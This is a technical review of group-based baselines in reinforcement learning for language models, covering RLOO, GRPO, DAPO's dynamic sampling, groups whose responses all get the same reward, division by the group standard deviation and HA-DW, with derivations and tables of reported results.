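A baseline averaged over G − 1 rewards is a rough estimate of the prompt's expected reward. If the rewards on a prompt have variance σ², the baseline has variance σ²/(G − 1), and the variance of the advantage rises from σ² to σ² × G/(G − 1). The increase is 100 per cent for G = 2, 33 per cent for G = 4, 14 per cent for G = 8 and 7 per cent for G = 16.

With four responses to a prompt whose success rate is 0.1, the three used to score any one response are all wrong 73 per cent of the time, and the baseline is then 0. Otherwise the baseline is at least 1/3, more than three times the true success rate. A wrong response therefore usually receives an advantage of 0, and otherwise one of −1/3 or lower. These advantages average −0.1 over many groups, which is correct, but no single group of four can produce that value.

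Noise in the baseline adds noise to the gradient. *Look Back* (2026) compares RLOO with REINFORCE that uses the exact expected reward, V(x), as its baseline, and derives the additional covariance from estimating the baseline from the group. This additional covariance is never negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/(G(G − 1)). Ordinary sampling noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/G, so the noise added by estimating V(x) soon becomes negligible as the group grows.

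Shrinkage is a partial remedy for small groups. It moves each prompt's estimate part of the way towards the average over other prompts. Zeng and colleagues develop shrinkage baselines. The gain depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.4 and half 0.6, with four responses each. The leave-one-out baseline has a mean squared error of 0.08, although each prompt's true success rate is only 0.1 from the overall mean. The best mixture of the prompt's own estimate and the overall mean puts 11 per cent of the weight on the prompt's own estimate and cuts the error to 0.009. With success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the best mixture puts 84 per cent on the prompt's own estimate, and the error falls only from 0.030 to 0.025.

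### One advantage for the whole response

A group baseline compares complete responses, so unlike a critic, it cannot distinguish a good step from a later mistake. In the group above, every token of a wrong response gets an advantage of −1/3. This adds noise rather than bias, but averaging out the noise can take many samples when a response has thousands of tokens and only a few determine the outcome.

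Venkatraman and colleagues ran one of the few recent direct comparisons of group baselines and critics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three baselines: the group mean, an ordinary value model, and a value model that also received information withheld from the policy, such as the reference answer. The reference answer exists before the policy generates a response, so it meets the independence condition. They set λ to 1 throughout, so an inaccurate critic adds no bias.

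On a mixture of short reasoning puzzles with groups of 8, training with either value model reached higher training rewards than training with the group mean. On a task of predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, with groups of 4, the ordinary value model did slightly worse than the group mean, while the better-informed one, which received the other three responses and their rewards, outperformed both. These results, averaged over two or three runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, suggest that a value model can beat a group baseline, but that an ordinary one does not do so reliably.

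The leave-one-out baseline can be seen as a simple critic that uses only the rewards of the other responses and needs no training. Venkatraman and colleagues also combine it with a learned critic in a method called TETHER, which gives more weight to the learned critic when its predictions are accurate and relies on the leave-one-out baseline when they are poor.

### More responses per prompt or more prompts per batch

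For a fixed number of responses in a batch, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Larger groups give a better baseline, whereas more prompts average out the differences between the gradients that different prompts call for. The covariance formula of Choi and colleagues from the first section makes it possible to weigh these effects against each other. Let W be the noise of a single response's gradient under an exact baseline, and D the variation in the true gradient from prompt to prompt. With B responses in total and G per prompt, the noise of an RLOO batch is approximately

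(1/B) × (W × G/(G − 1) + G × D)

The first term falls as G grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at G = 1 + √(W/D). The table shows the noise for 512 responses, relative to the noise at the best group size listed in each column.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | W = 9D | W = 49D | W = 400D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
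| 16 | 32 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 16 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 1.01 |

The ratio of W to D depends on the model and the dataset and can change during training, so the formula alone cannot determine the best group size. Under the formula, groups of 4 to 16 are close to the best over a wide range of ratios, and groups of 2 are wasteful unless gradients differ greatly between prompts. A group baseline needs at least two responses per prompt, because it compares them with each other. Xu and Ding's SPO can use a single response because it takes its estimate from earlier visits to the prompt.

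Responses to the same prompt can share the computation that reads the prompt, which saves time when prompts are long and answers short. A prompt contributes nothing if all its responses receive the same reward, and this is less likely in larger groups. However, a group's advantages can't be computed until its slowest response has finished. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that in asynchronous training this delay makes the finished responses more out of date.

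### The 2024 experiments with RLOO

Ahmadian and colleagues introduced RLOO to RLHF in 2024 and tested it with two and four responses per prompt. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to respond in dialogues (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, HH), and they trained Llama-7B only on the dialogues. All models had a context of 512 tokens. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses from the datasets.

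Besides PPO and REINFORCE with a running average, the comparison included two simpler alternatives. RAFT samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

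| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With four responses, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. The range of 3.2 to 20.3 points that Ahmadian and colleagues give in their introduction is the gap between PPO and a version of REINFORCE with a critic and λ = 1, not RLOO. In the final win rates, that gap is 2.8 to 20.3 points.

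RLOO's margin over PPO probably overstates the benefit of the baseline. On the dialogue dataset, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. Such short answers to requests for help most likely mean that PPO's training went wrong, and PPO also differs from RLOO in several other ways. But answer length does not explain the whole ranking. DPO's answers were the longest, at 104.4 tokens, and still won less often than RLOO's.

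REINFORCE with a running average is a closer comparison because, like RLOO, it treats the response as one action and has no critic. RLOO with two responses per prompt had win rates 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points higher. This is consistent with the expectation that a prompt-specific baseline works better than an overall average. But RLOO also averaged its gradient over more samples, because the number of responses per step grows with the group size, and the results do not separate the two effects.

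Going from two responses per prompt to four helped RLOO on two of the three tasks and hurt it on the third, raising its average win rate only from 61.3 to 61.9 per cent. RAFT's average rose from 56.1 to 59.5 per cent, perhaps because RAFT imitates only the best response, and the best of four is better than the best of two, whereas RLOO learns from every response. Ahmadian and colleagues show that with two responses, RLOO raises the log-probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, both in proportion to the difference in reward.

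With four responses per prompt, RLOO leads RAFT by 4.7, 1.6 and 0.8 points. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points with 1,000 test prompts, so the two smaller leads could easily be due to chance. The 2.2-point lead over DPO on Llama is similarly uncertain.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. The noise lowered the rewards reached in training for both RLOO and RAFT, but far more for RAFT at the two higher levels. This is expected, because RAFT picks the response with the highest noisy score, which is often the one whose score the noise raised most. In RLOO, independent noise with a mean of zero makes the advantages less precise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The test did not include PPO or DPO, so it supports RLOO's robustness only relative to RAFT. A stronger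 penalty for drifting from the starting model also affected RAFT more than RLOO.

All of these results come from experiments with short answers, reward models and 7-billion-parameter language models that are now several generations old. Ahmadian and colleagues used only GPT-4 as a judge and did not check its preferences against human ones.

### RLOO in 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses RLOO mainly where a program or another model can check the answer. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using 2 prompts per update and 32 responses to each prompt. They gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Once every response to a prompt follows the format, each earns at least 10 points, and the leave-one-out baseline subtracts this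 shared amount.

Wan and colleagues, whose agents answer questions by searching the web, chose 64 questions with 8 responses each. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) applies RLOO to a model that predicts where to click on a screen and reports more stable learning and better results than with GRPO.

Because the two baselines give advantages that differ only in scale, leaving out the credited response can help RLOO outperform GRPO only through that change of scale. If the scale is not the cause, another difference between the methods must be, such as GRPO's two divisions or the older samples that Wan and colleagues hold responsible. In their implementation, GRPO sampled from a copy of the policy that they refreshed only every 8 steps. In three runs of each method, the policies trained with RLOO also learned to write longer responses and read more web pages than those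 trained with GRPO. Wan and colleagues suggest that fresh samples let the policy move further from its starting point in the same number of updates.

*What Broke & Why* therefore advises practitioners to start with plain GRPO and to expect RLOO's results to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

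## Groups whose responses all get the same reward, and how many responses to sample

If all responses in a group receive the same reward, a group baseline makes every advantage zero. The prompt then adds nothing to the update, although the run has used compute to generate the responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. A group with both right and wrong responses is mixed.

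### How often groups are silent

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, G independent responses are all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is the sum:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | < 0.1% | < 0.1% | < 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
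| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

The share of silent groups in a training run therefore depends on how many very easy and very hard prompts the dataset contains. Bay and Yearick estimated this share for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They applied the formula to these rates and found that 59 per cent of groups would be silent at G = 4, 44 per cent at G = 8, 32 per cent at G = 16 and 17 per cent at G = 64.

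The formula overstates the share somewhat, because chance pushes some measured success rates closer to 0 or 1 than the true ones. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts avoids this error and gave 43 per cent at G = 8 and 30 per cent at G = 16. At G = 64 the share is 11.2 per cent, since the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 per cent of the problems and solved all 64 on another 7.2 per cent. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as giving every response the same reward at any group size. That is probably wrong for some of them, because a model with a 0.01 chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

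These figures describe one fixed model. As training raises success rates, more groups become silent because every response is right.

### Dynamic sampling

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The training code generates a group of responses for each prompt, discards the groups whose responses all get the same reward, and draws more prompts from the dataset until the batch is full. Without this step, fewer prompts contribute to each update as training goes on, and the gradient becomes noisier.

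A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with groups of 16 responses and batches of 512 prompts, scored 42 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with the other DAPO changes and 50 per cent once dynamic sampling was added. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three problems. Dynamic sampling was the last change added, so its effect on plain GRPO could be larger or smaller.

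Dynamic sampling requires generating more responses. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. Some of these extra samples are in groups with mixed rewards that no longer fit in the batch, and its training code saves those groups for the next update. *DAPO* argues that the extra prompts need not slow training much when all responses are generated together, because a few very long responses determine the waiting time anyway. *What Broke & Why* recommends dynamic sampling as the one DAPO idea to adopt for mathematics, despite the extra generation.

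*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports an experiment with groups of 8 in which dynamic sampling led to lower accuracy after about step 75 and added more than 25 per cent to the computation time per step. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the inferior ones. But DAPO's filter keeps or drops whole groups, so the cause of the result remains unclear.

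### Which replacement rules change the objective

Discarding groups on the basis of their rewards looks like a source of bias. Whether it is one depends on what takes their place.

Let g(x) be the average update from a group for prompt x, counting silent groups as zero, and let m(x) be the chance that the group is mixed. The average update from mixed groups alone is g(x)/m(x), which is larger. But under dynamic sampling, prompt x also enters the batch less often, in proportion to m(x). The product is

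m(x) × g(x)/m(x) = g(x)

The only remaining change is that the expected gradient is divided by the average of m(x) over the dataset, because the batch is always full. If 44 per cent of groups have no variation in reward, the expected gradient grows by a factor of 1/0.56, or about 1.8. This factor is the same for every prompt, so the prompts' relative weights don't change.

If the code instead redraws the same prompt until its group is mixed, the prompt enters the batch every time, and nothing offsets the larger average update. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, a group is mixed 34 per cent of the time, so redrawing multiplies the prompt's weight by about 3 and takes about 24 responses to obtain one usable group of 8.

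The next table shows a prompt's weight in the expected RLOO update for G = 8, using the one-parameter policy from the first section.

| Success rate | Silent groups stay in the batch | Fresh prompts replace them | Same prompt redrawn until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.446 | 0.252 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.128 |

The prompt at 0.5 counts 25 times as much as the prompt at 0.01 with fresh prompts, just as it does without filtering, but only twice as much with redrawing. Redrawing therefore changes the objective, which may be desirable.

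Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a separate one-parameter policy. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached a mean success rate of 0.99, and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, reached 0.88. The version they label DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Every prompt receives an update at every step, so this version seems to redraw the same prompt. If so, part of its speed on hard prompts comes from extra weight that DAPO's own procedure does not give them.

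A third rule, used in *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), fills the gap without generating new responses. It repeats mixed groups from the same batch, starting with those that have the highest share of correct responses, until the number of groups is a multiple of the mini-batch size. If 287 of 512 groups are mixed and each mini-batch holds 64, the code repeats 33 groups to reach 320. The drawback is that the easiest of the mixed prompts get double weight.

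*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty. Filtering does increase their share of the batch, but it doesn't change the balance of the update, because the groups it removes from hard prompts have identical rewards and contributed nothing before filtering. The paper is right that, with a fixed group size, dynamic sampling gets no additional signal from a hard prompt.

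### Larger groups for hard prompts

*Reinforce-Ada* therefore assigns larger sampling budgets to harder prompts. Bay and Yearick propose a formula for how large a group should be. They show that with rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's update for a group with k correct responses, before any averaging over length, is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (mean gradient of correct responses − mean gradient of wrong responses)

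The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It averages less than √(p(1 − p)), the value for an infinitely large group, partly because it is zero in silent groups. Bay and Yearick call the ratio of the two the gradient fidelity and approximate it by

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

The algebra is correct and follows from a second-order expansion of the square root, using the variance p(1 − p)/G of the group mean. With G = 8, the exact sum gives a fidelity of 93 per cent at p = 0.5 and 54 per cent at p = 0.05, matching the paper's figures. The table below gives the paper's calculated group sizes, with the approximation in brackets.

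| Success rate | 90% fidelity | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

This table applies only to updates divided by the group's standard deviation, so it does not give the number of responses that a prompt needs in general. RLOO's expected gradient is exact for any group of two or more, silent groups included, because mixed groups are rarer on hard prompts but produce correspondingly larger updates. Even for GRPO, low fidelity is not necessarily a defect, because raising it moves the update further from the gradient of the plain success rate. In the one-parameter policy, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 has 0.19 times the weight of a prompt at 0.5 if the objective is the plain success rate. GRPO gives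 it 0.25 times the weight at G = 8 and 0.44 times in the limit of large groups.

Small groups also waste fewer correct responses than the share of groups with identical rewards suggests. A correct response has no effect on the update only if all the others in its group are correct too, and at p = 0.05 and G = 8 the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Sixteen responses contain 0.8 correct ones on average, whether they form one group of 16 or two groups of 8. Larger groups help on hard prompts mainly because they provide more responses, and somewhat because they make the baseline less noisy.

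Sampling more responses to hard prompts still makes sense if rare successes are worth more than extra responses to prompts of medium difficulty. But the code should fix the group sizes before scoring the responses, because sampling until a correct response appears can change the prompt's weight in the same way as redrawing does.

### Learning from silent groups

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero only because the baseline is computed from those rewards. A baseline from a critic or from SPO's stored estimate gives nonzero advantages. For example, if the baseline equals the prompt's true expected reward of 0.05, each response in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −0.05.

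Bay and Yearick mention a simpler method that scores each response against a constant and uses only the sign of the difference. If right responses get +1 and wrong ones −1, this is the same as subtracting 0.5 from a reward of 1 or 0 and doubling the result. The method adds no bias, but 0.5 is a poor baseline for a hard prompt. At p = 0.05, the mean squared advantage (before the doubling) is 0.25, more than five times the 0.0475 from an exact baseline.

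An all-wrong group also contains little information. The log-probability gradients of all possible responses average to zero, so on a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, lowering the probability of a wrong response moves the parameters, on average, in the same direction as raising the probability of a correct one, but only 1/19 as far. The rest of each wrong response's gradient is noise that differs from one response to the next. If the success rate is exactly zero, the expected gradient is zero with any valid baseline.

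### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a group baseline leads to systematic errors in estimating a prompt's difficulty. The first version, from January, calls the advantage estimator "inherently biased" and says that it underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. The revised version limits this claim to groups whose responses don't all get the same reward, and states that the average error over all groups is zero.

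The restriction to mixed groups produces the whole effect. A mixed group of 8 has at least one correct response, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. If the true success rate is 0.05, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. Yang and colleagues derive its average over mixed groups:

(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

At a success rate of p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, the baseline averages 0.149 in groups with mixed rewards, about three times the success rate. In silent groups, where every response gets the same reward, the baseline is almost always 0, which is too low. The average over both kinds of group is 0.05.

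The table compares the average advantages for this prompt.

| Response | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.95 | +0.95 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.166 | −0.05 |

For a right response, the drop from 0.95 to 0.83 comes from the constant factor (G − 1)/G = 7/8 in the previous section, and the leave-one-out baseline removes it. The drop is proportionally about the same on easier prompts, unless nearly all responses are right, so it does not put hard prompts at a particular disadvantage.

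The 30 per cent of wrong responses to this prompt that are in mixed groups receive −0.166, about three times the correct penalty of −0.05. The other 70 per cent are in silent groups and receive no penalty, so the average over all wrong responses is correct.

Training depends on the expected update, which includes silent groups whether the code keeps them as zeros or skips them. The group-mean update is therefore unbiased up to the factor 7/8. The conditional error that Yang and colleagues describe is real, but it changes the balance between prompts only under a rule such as redrawing the same prompt. Their own runs used no such rule, according to their hyperparameter table, which lists filtering as off for every method, including DAPO.

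Their empirical check is also less clear than the theory. They took 50 problems from the MATH dataset on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct response out of 8, and sampled 128 responses to each. The group mean of 0.125 had been too high on 24 of the problems, where fewer than 16 of the 128 responses were correct, and about right or too low on the other 26. In a second dataset, it had been too high on only 15 of 50. The training code has access to a group's mean but not the true success rate, and whether a mean of 0.125 is too high depends on the mix of problems in the dataset.

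Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a related argument against dynamic sampling. They calculate that with a success probability of p = 0.1 and G = 8 responses per prompt, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by 1.92 and leaves that of correct responses almost unchanged, and they conclude that training on hard prompts concentrates on avoiding errors. But 1.92 is 1 divided by the probability that a wrong response's group survives the filter, and the expected update also multiplies by that probability, which cancels the factor.

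Their remedy doubles the advantage of correct responses when less than half the group is correct. With an exact baseline and no division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the prompt's expected gradient by 2 − p, which gives hard prompts nearly twice their previous weight. In runs with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. Gan and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate the scores. The gain supports giving hard prompts more weight, but it doesn't show that dynamic sampling had distorted the update.

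### HA-DW: bias correction or reweighting

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches and compares it with q, the share of correct responses in the current group. It then multiplies each advantage by

λ × exp(±|q − C|)

The sign is positive for right responses to prompts harder than C and for wrong responses to prompts easier than C, and negative otherwise. The constant λ is the same for all responses.

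On five mathematics benchmarks with groups of 8, HA-DW raised GRPO's average accuracy from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It also improved DAPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses the probability of the whole response, by an average of 0.9 to 2.7 points. In five repeated runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, HA-DW improved GRPO by 1.4 to 3.2 points depending on the benchmark, well above the variation between runs. HA-DW leads to longer responses, but a gain of 1.5 points remained when both methods were limited to 120 million generated tokens.

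The improvement therefore looks genuine, but several facts suggest that it does not come from removing a bias.

- **Large groups.** The conditional error vanishes as groups grow, whereas the HA-DW multiplier does not. In a very large group with exact advantages, it still changes them whenever q differs from C.
- **Size of the correction.** At p = 0.05 and G = 8, 83 per cent of mixed groups have exactly one right response, with an advantage of 0.875 before any division by the standard deviation. If C is 0.5 and λ is 1.3, one of the best values in the experiments, HA-DW raises this to 1.65. The true advantage is 0.95.
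- **The constant λ.** Raising λ from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the average accuracy from 47.4 to 48.7 per cent, more than half of the total gain. A constant multiplier has no connection with difficulty, and the optimizer should cancel most of it, so this part of the gain is hard to explain.
- **Groups of 16.** Doubling the group size cuts the conditional error of the baseline at p = 0.05 from 0.099 to 0.039. Yet plain GRPO with groups of 16 averaged only 47.0 per cent, less than HA-DW with groups of 8.

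If the multiplier is a for right responses and b for wrong ones, the prompt's expected gradient in a large group is multiplied by a(1 − p) + bp, where p is the success rate. With C = 0.5 and λ = 1, this factor is 1 at a success rate of 0.5 and 1.36 at both 0.125 and 0.875. HA-DW therefore gives more weight to both hard and easy prompts, and on easy ones it strengthens the penalty for rare mistakes. Applying the multiplier only to hard prompts gave an average of 48.2 per cent, so most of the gain does not depend on the easy ones.

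Useful reweighting is the more plausible explanation, but the experiments do not establish this because they compare HA-DW with GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, and not with RLOO or a fixed weight for each level of difficulty. Giving hard prompts extra weight also makes training depend more on their rewards being correct. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards of some hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

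## Dividing by the group's standard deviation: how it reweights easy and hard prompts

A group baseline removes the prompt's average reward from the update. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that the proof about baselines does not cover. The DeepSeekMath paper gives every token of response i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Code usually adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. After the division, the advantages in any other group have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 10 and 0, or of 0.51 and 0.50.

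If one of eight responses is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which gives 2.47 and −0.35. This changes only the overall scale, as long as all groups are the same size.

### One prompt's update

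With rewards of 1 and 0, let q = k/G be the share of correct responses in the group. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so a correct response gets the advantage (1 − q)/σ and a wrong one gets −q/σ. Let g₊ be the mean log-probability gradient of the correct responses and g₋ that of the wrong ones. Correct responses make up a share q of the group and wrong ones a share 1 − q, so the average over the group is

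q × ((1 − q)/σ) × g₊ − (1 − q) × (q/σ) × g₋ = (q(1 − q)/σ) × (g₊ − g₋) = σ × (g₊ − g₋)

The last step uses q(1 − q) = σ². Without the division, the factor is σ², the same as RLOO's apart from the constant G/(G − 1). With or without the division, the update pushes the policy from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, and only the factor in front differs. The result is exact for any mixed group and any policy, provided the code uses each batch for a single update and does not average over response length.

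Thrampoulidis and colleagues stated this formula in 2025, and Bay and Yearick centred their analysis on it. Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is true of their one-parameter policy, where g₊ − g₋ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of g₊ − g₋ can vary too. When only one response is correct, g₊ is that response's gradient at full length, whereas averaging several differing gradients would shorten it. If the gradients of different responses are equally long and roughly perpendicular to each other, GRPO's update has the same length for every mixed group. σ therefore weights the comparison between right and wrong responses, but it doesn't necessarily equal the distance that the parameters move.

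### Why a large advantage does not mean a large update

The figures for groups of eight contradict the common claim that GRPO trains hardest on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update factor, GRPO | Update factor, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
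| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A lone correct response has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each correct response in an evenly split group. But the evenly split group has four correct responses, so its update factor is larger (0.50 compared with 0.33). An even split has the largest factor whether or not we divide by the standard deviation.

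Without division by the standard deviation, a prompt with one correct response in eight has 44 per cent of the weight of an evenly split prompt. With it, the prompt has 66 per cent. The division therefore increases the relative weight of very easy and very hard prompts, but they still weigh less than prompts of medium difficulty.

Dividing by σ makes every factor in the GRPO column at least twice as large, because σ is never above 0.5. The learning rate and the Adam optimizer offset most of this common increase, but they don't undo the change in the relative weights of the prompts.

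### The objective that GRPO climbs

The update on one group leads to a statement about the whole training objective. The correct responses to a prompt have a total probability of p. Averaged over all of them, the log-probability gradient is

(1/p) Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇p / p

where the sums run over correct responses only. The same calculation for the wrong responses gives −∇p/(1 − p), since their total probability is 1 − p. The difference between the two averages is ∇p/(p(1 − p)).

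In a very large group, the share of correct responses q equals the success rate p. Multiplying the difference by the two update factors gives

- without the division: p(1 − p) × ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p
- with the division: √(p(1 − p)) × ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))

Without the division, the update performs gradient ascent on the average success rate over the prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation weights the gradient of each prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reached this result independently of Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

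On the plain success rate, a gain of four percentage points counts the same whatever the starting rate. On the arcsine scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.25, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.08, so the first gain counts about three times as much. The scale is symmetric, so a gain from 0.95 to 0.99 also adds 0.25.

Both functions rise with p, so both are highest when the model solves every prompt every time. If the training set contained a single prompt, or if the model could eventually solve everything, the choice between them would affect only the path of training. It affects the result when the model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling over the plain success rate. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification,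 where the better one depends on the task.

### The reweighting at practical group sizes

In the large-group formula, the weight on ∇p grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Real groups have no such extreme weights. Davis and Recht derive the exact expected weight for a group of any size:

w(p) = Σ P(s) × (b_s − a_s)

Here P(s) is the probability that s of the other G − 1 responses are correct. In that case, a response gets advantage b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. The weight is the average gap between these two advantages.

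For RLOO the gap is always 1. For GRPO with eight responses, the gap is 2.65 if the other seven are all wrong, because a correct response would get an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one would get 0, since all eight rewards would be equal. If three or four of the others are correct, the gap is 1.77. The weight therefore never exceeds √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight. The table gives GRPO's weights relative to a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, and every entry would be 1 without division by the standard deviation.

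| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

With groups of eight responses, dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of a prompt that the model solves 5 per cent of the time by only a third. For extremely easy or hard prompts, the weight is multiplied by a factor that approaches 1.43 with 8 responses, 2.0 with 16 and 4.0 with 64. A larger group therefore changes GRPO's objective as well as reducing its noise, whereas for RLOO it only reduces noise. This change in objective can confound any experiment that varies the group size to test something else.

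Yang and colleagues describe the same limit on the weight as a bias that remains after dividing by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 0.05, dividing the true advantage of a correct response by the true standard deviation gives 4.36, but the average in groups of eight is about 2.35. That is 54 per cent of the true value, the gradient fidelity given in the previous section, and here too the shortfall brings GRPO closer to maximizing the plain success rate.

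Davis and Recht show that as the constant ε in the denominator grows, the objective moves from the arcsine towards the plain success rate. The small ε typically used has almost no effect when rewards are 0 or 1, because a group of eight responses that includes both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

### The difficulty-bias argument

Liu and colleagues find that dividing by the group's standard deviation does not follow from the objective. They note that reinforcement learning methods commonly normalize advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the entire batch. Using a separate standard deviation for each question gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by response length, so their training results do not show the effect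 of either change alone.

The derivation above supports that description, but a different objective can still produce a model that does better, for example on test problems harder than the training problems.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much weight the division shifts among problems in Big-Math. They gave each problem a share of the total weight proportional to its update factor and counted problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 as extreme.

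| Share of the total update factor | No division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems, very large groups | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Problems between 0.4 and 0.6, very large groups | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Extreme problems, simulated training with groups of 8 | 14.3% | 17.0% |

The increase from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent is the largest the division could cause on this dataset. In the simulation with groups of eight, the share rises by less than three percentage points. These shares also assume that g₊ − g₋ has the same length for every problem, as it does in a one-parameter policy, so they do not measure gradients in a language model.

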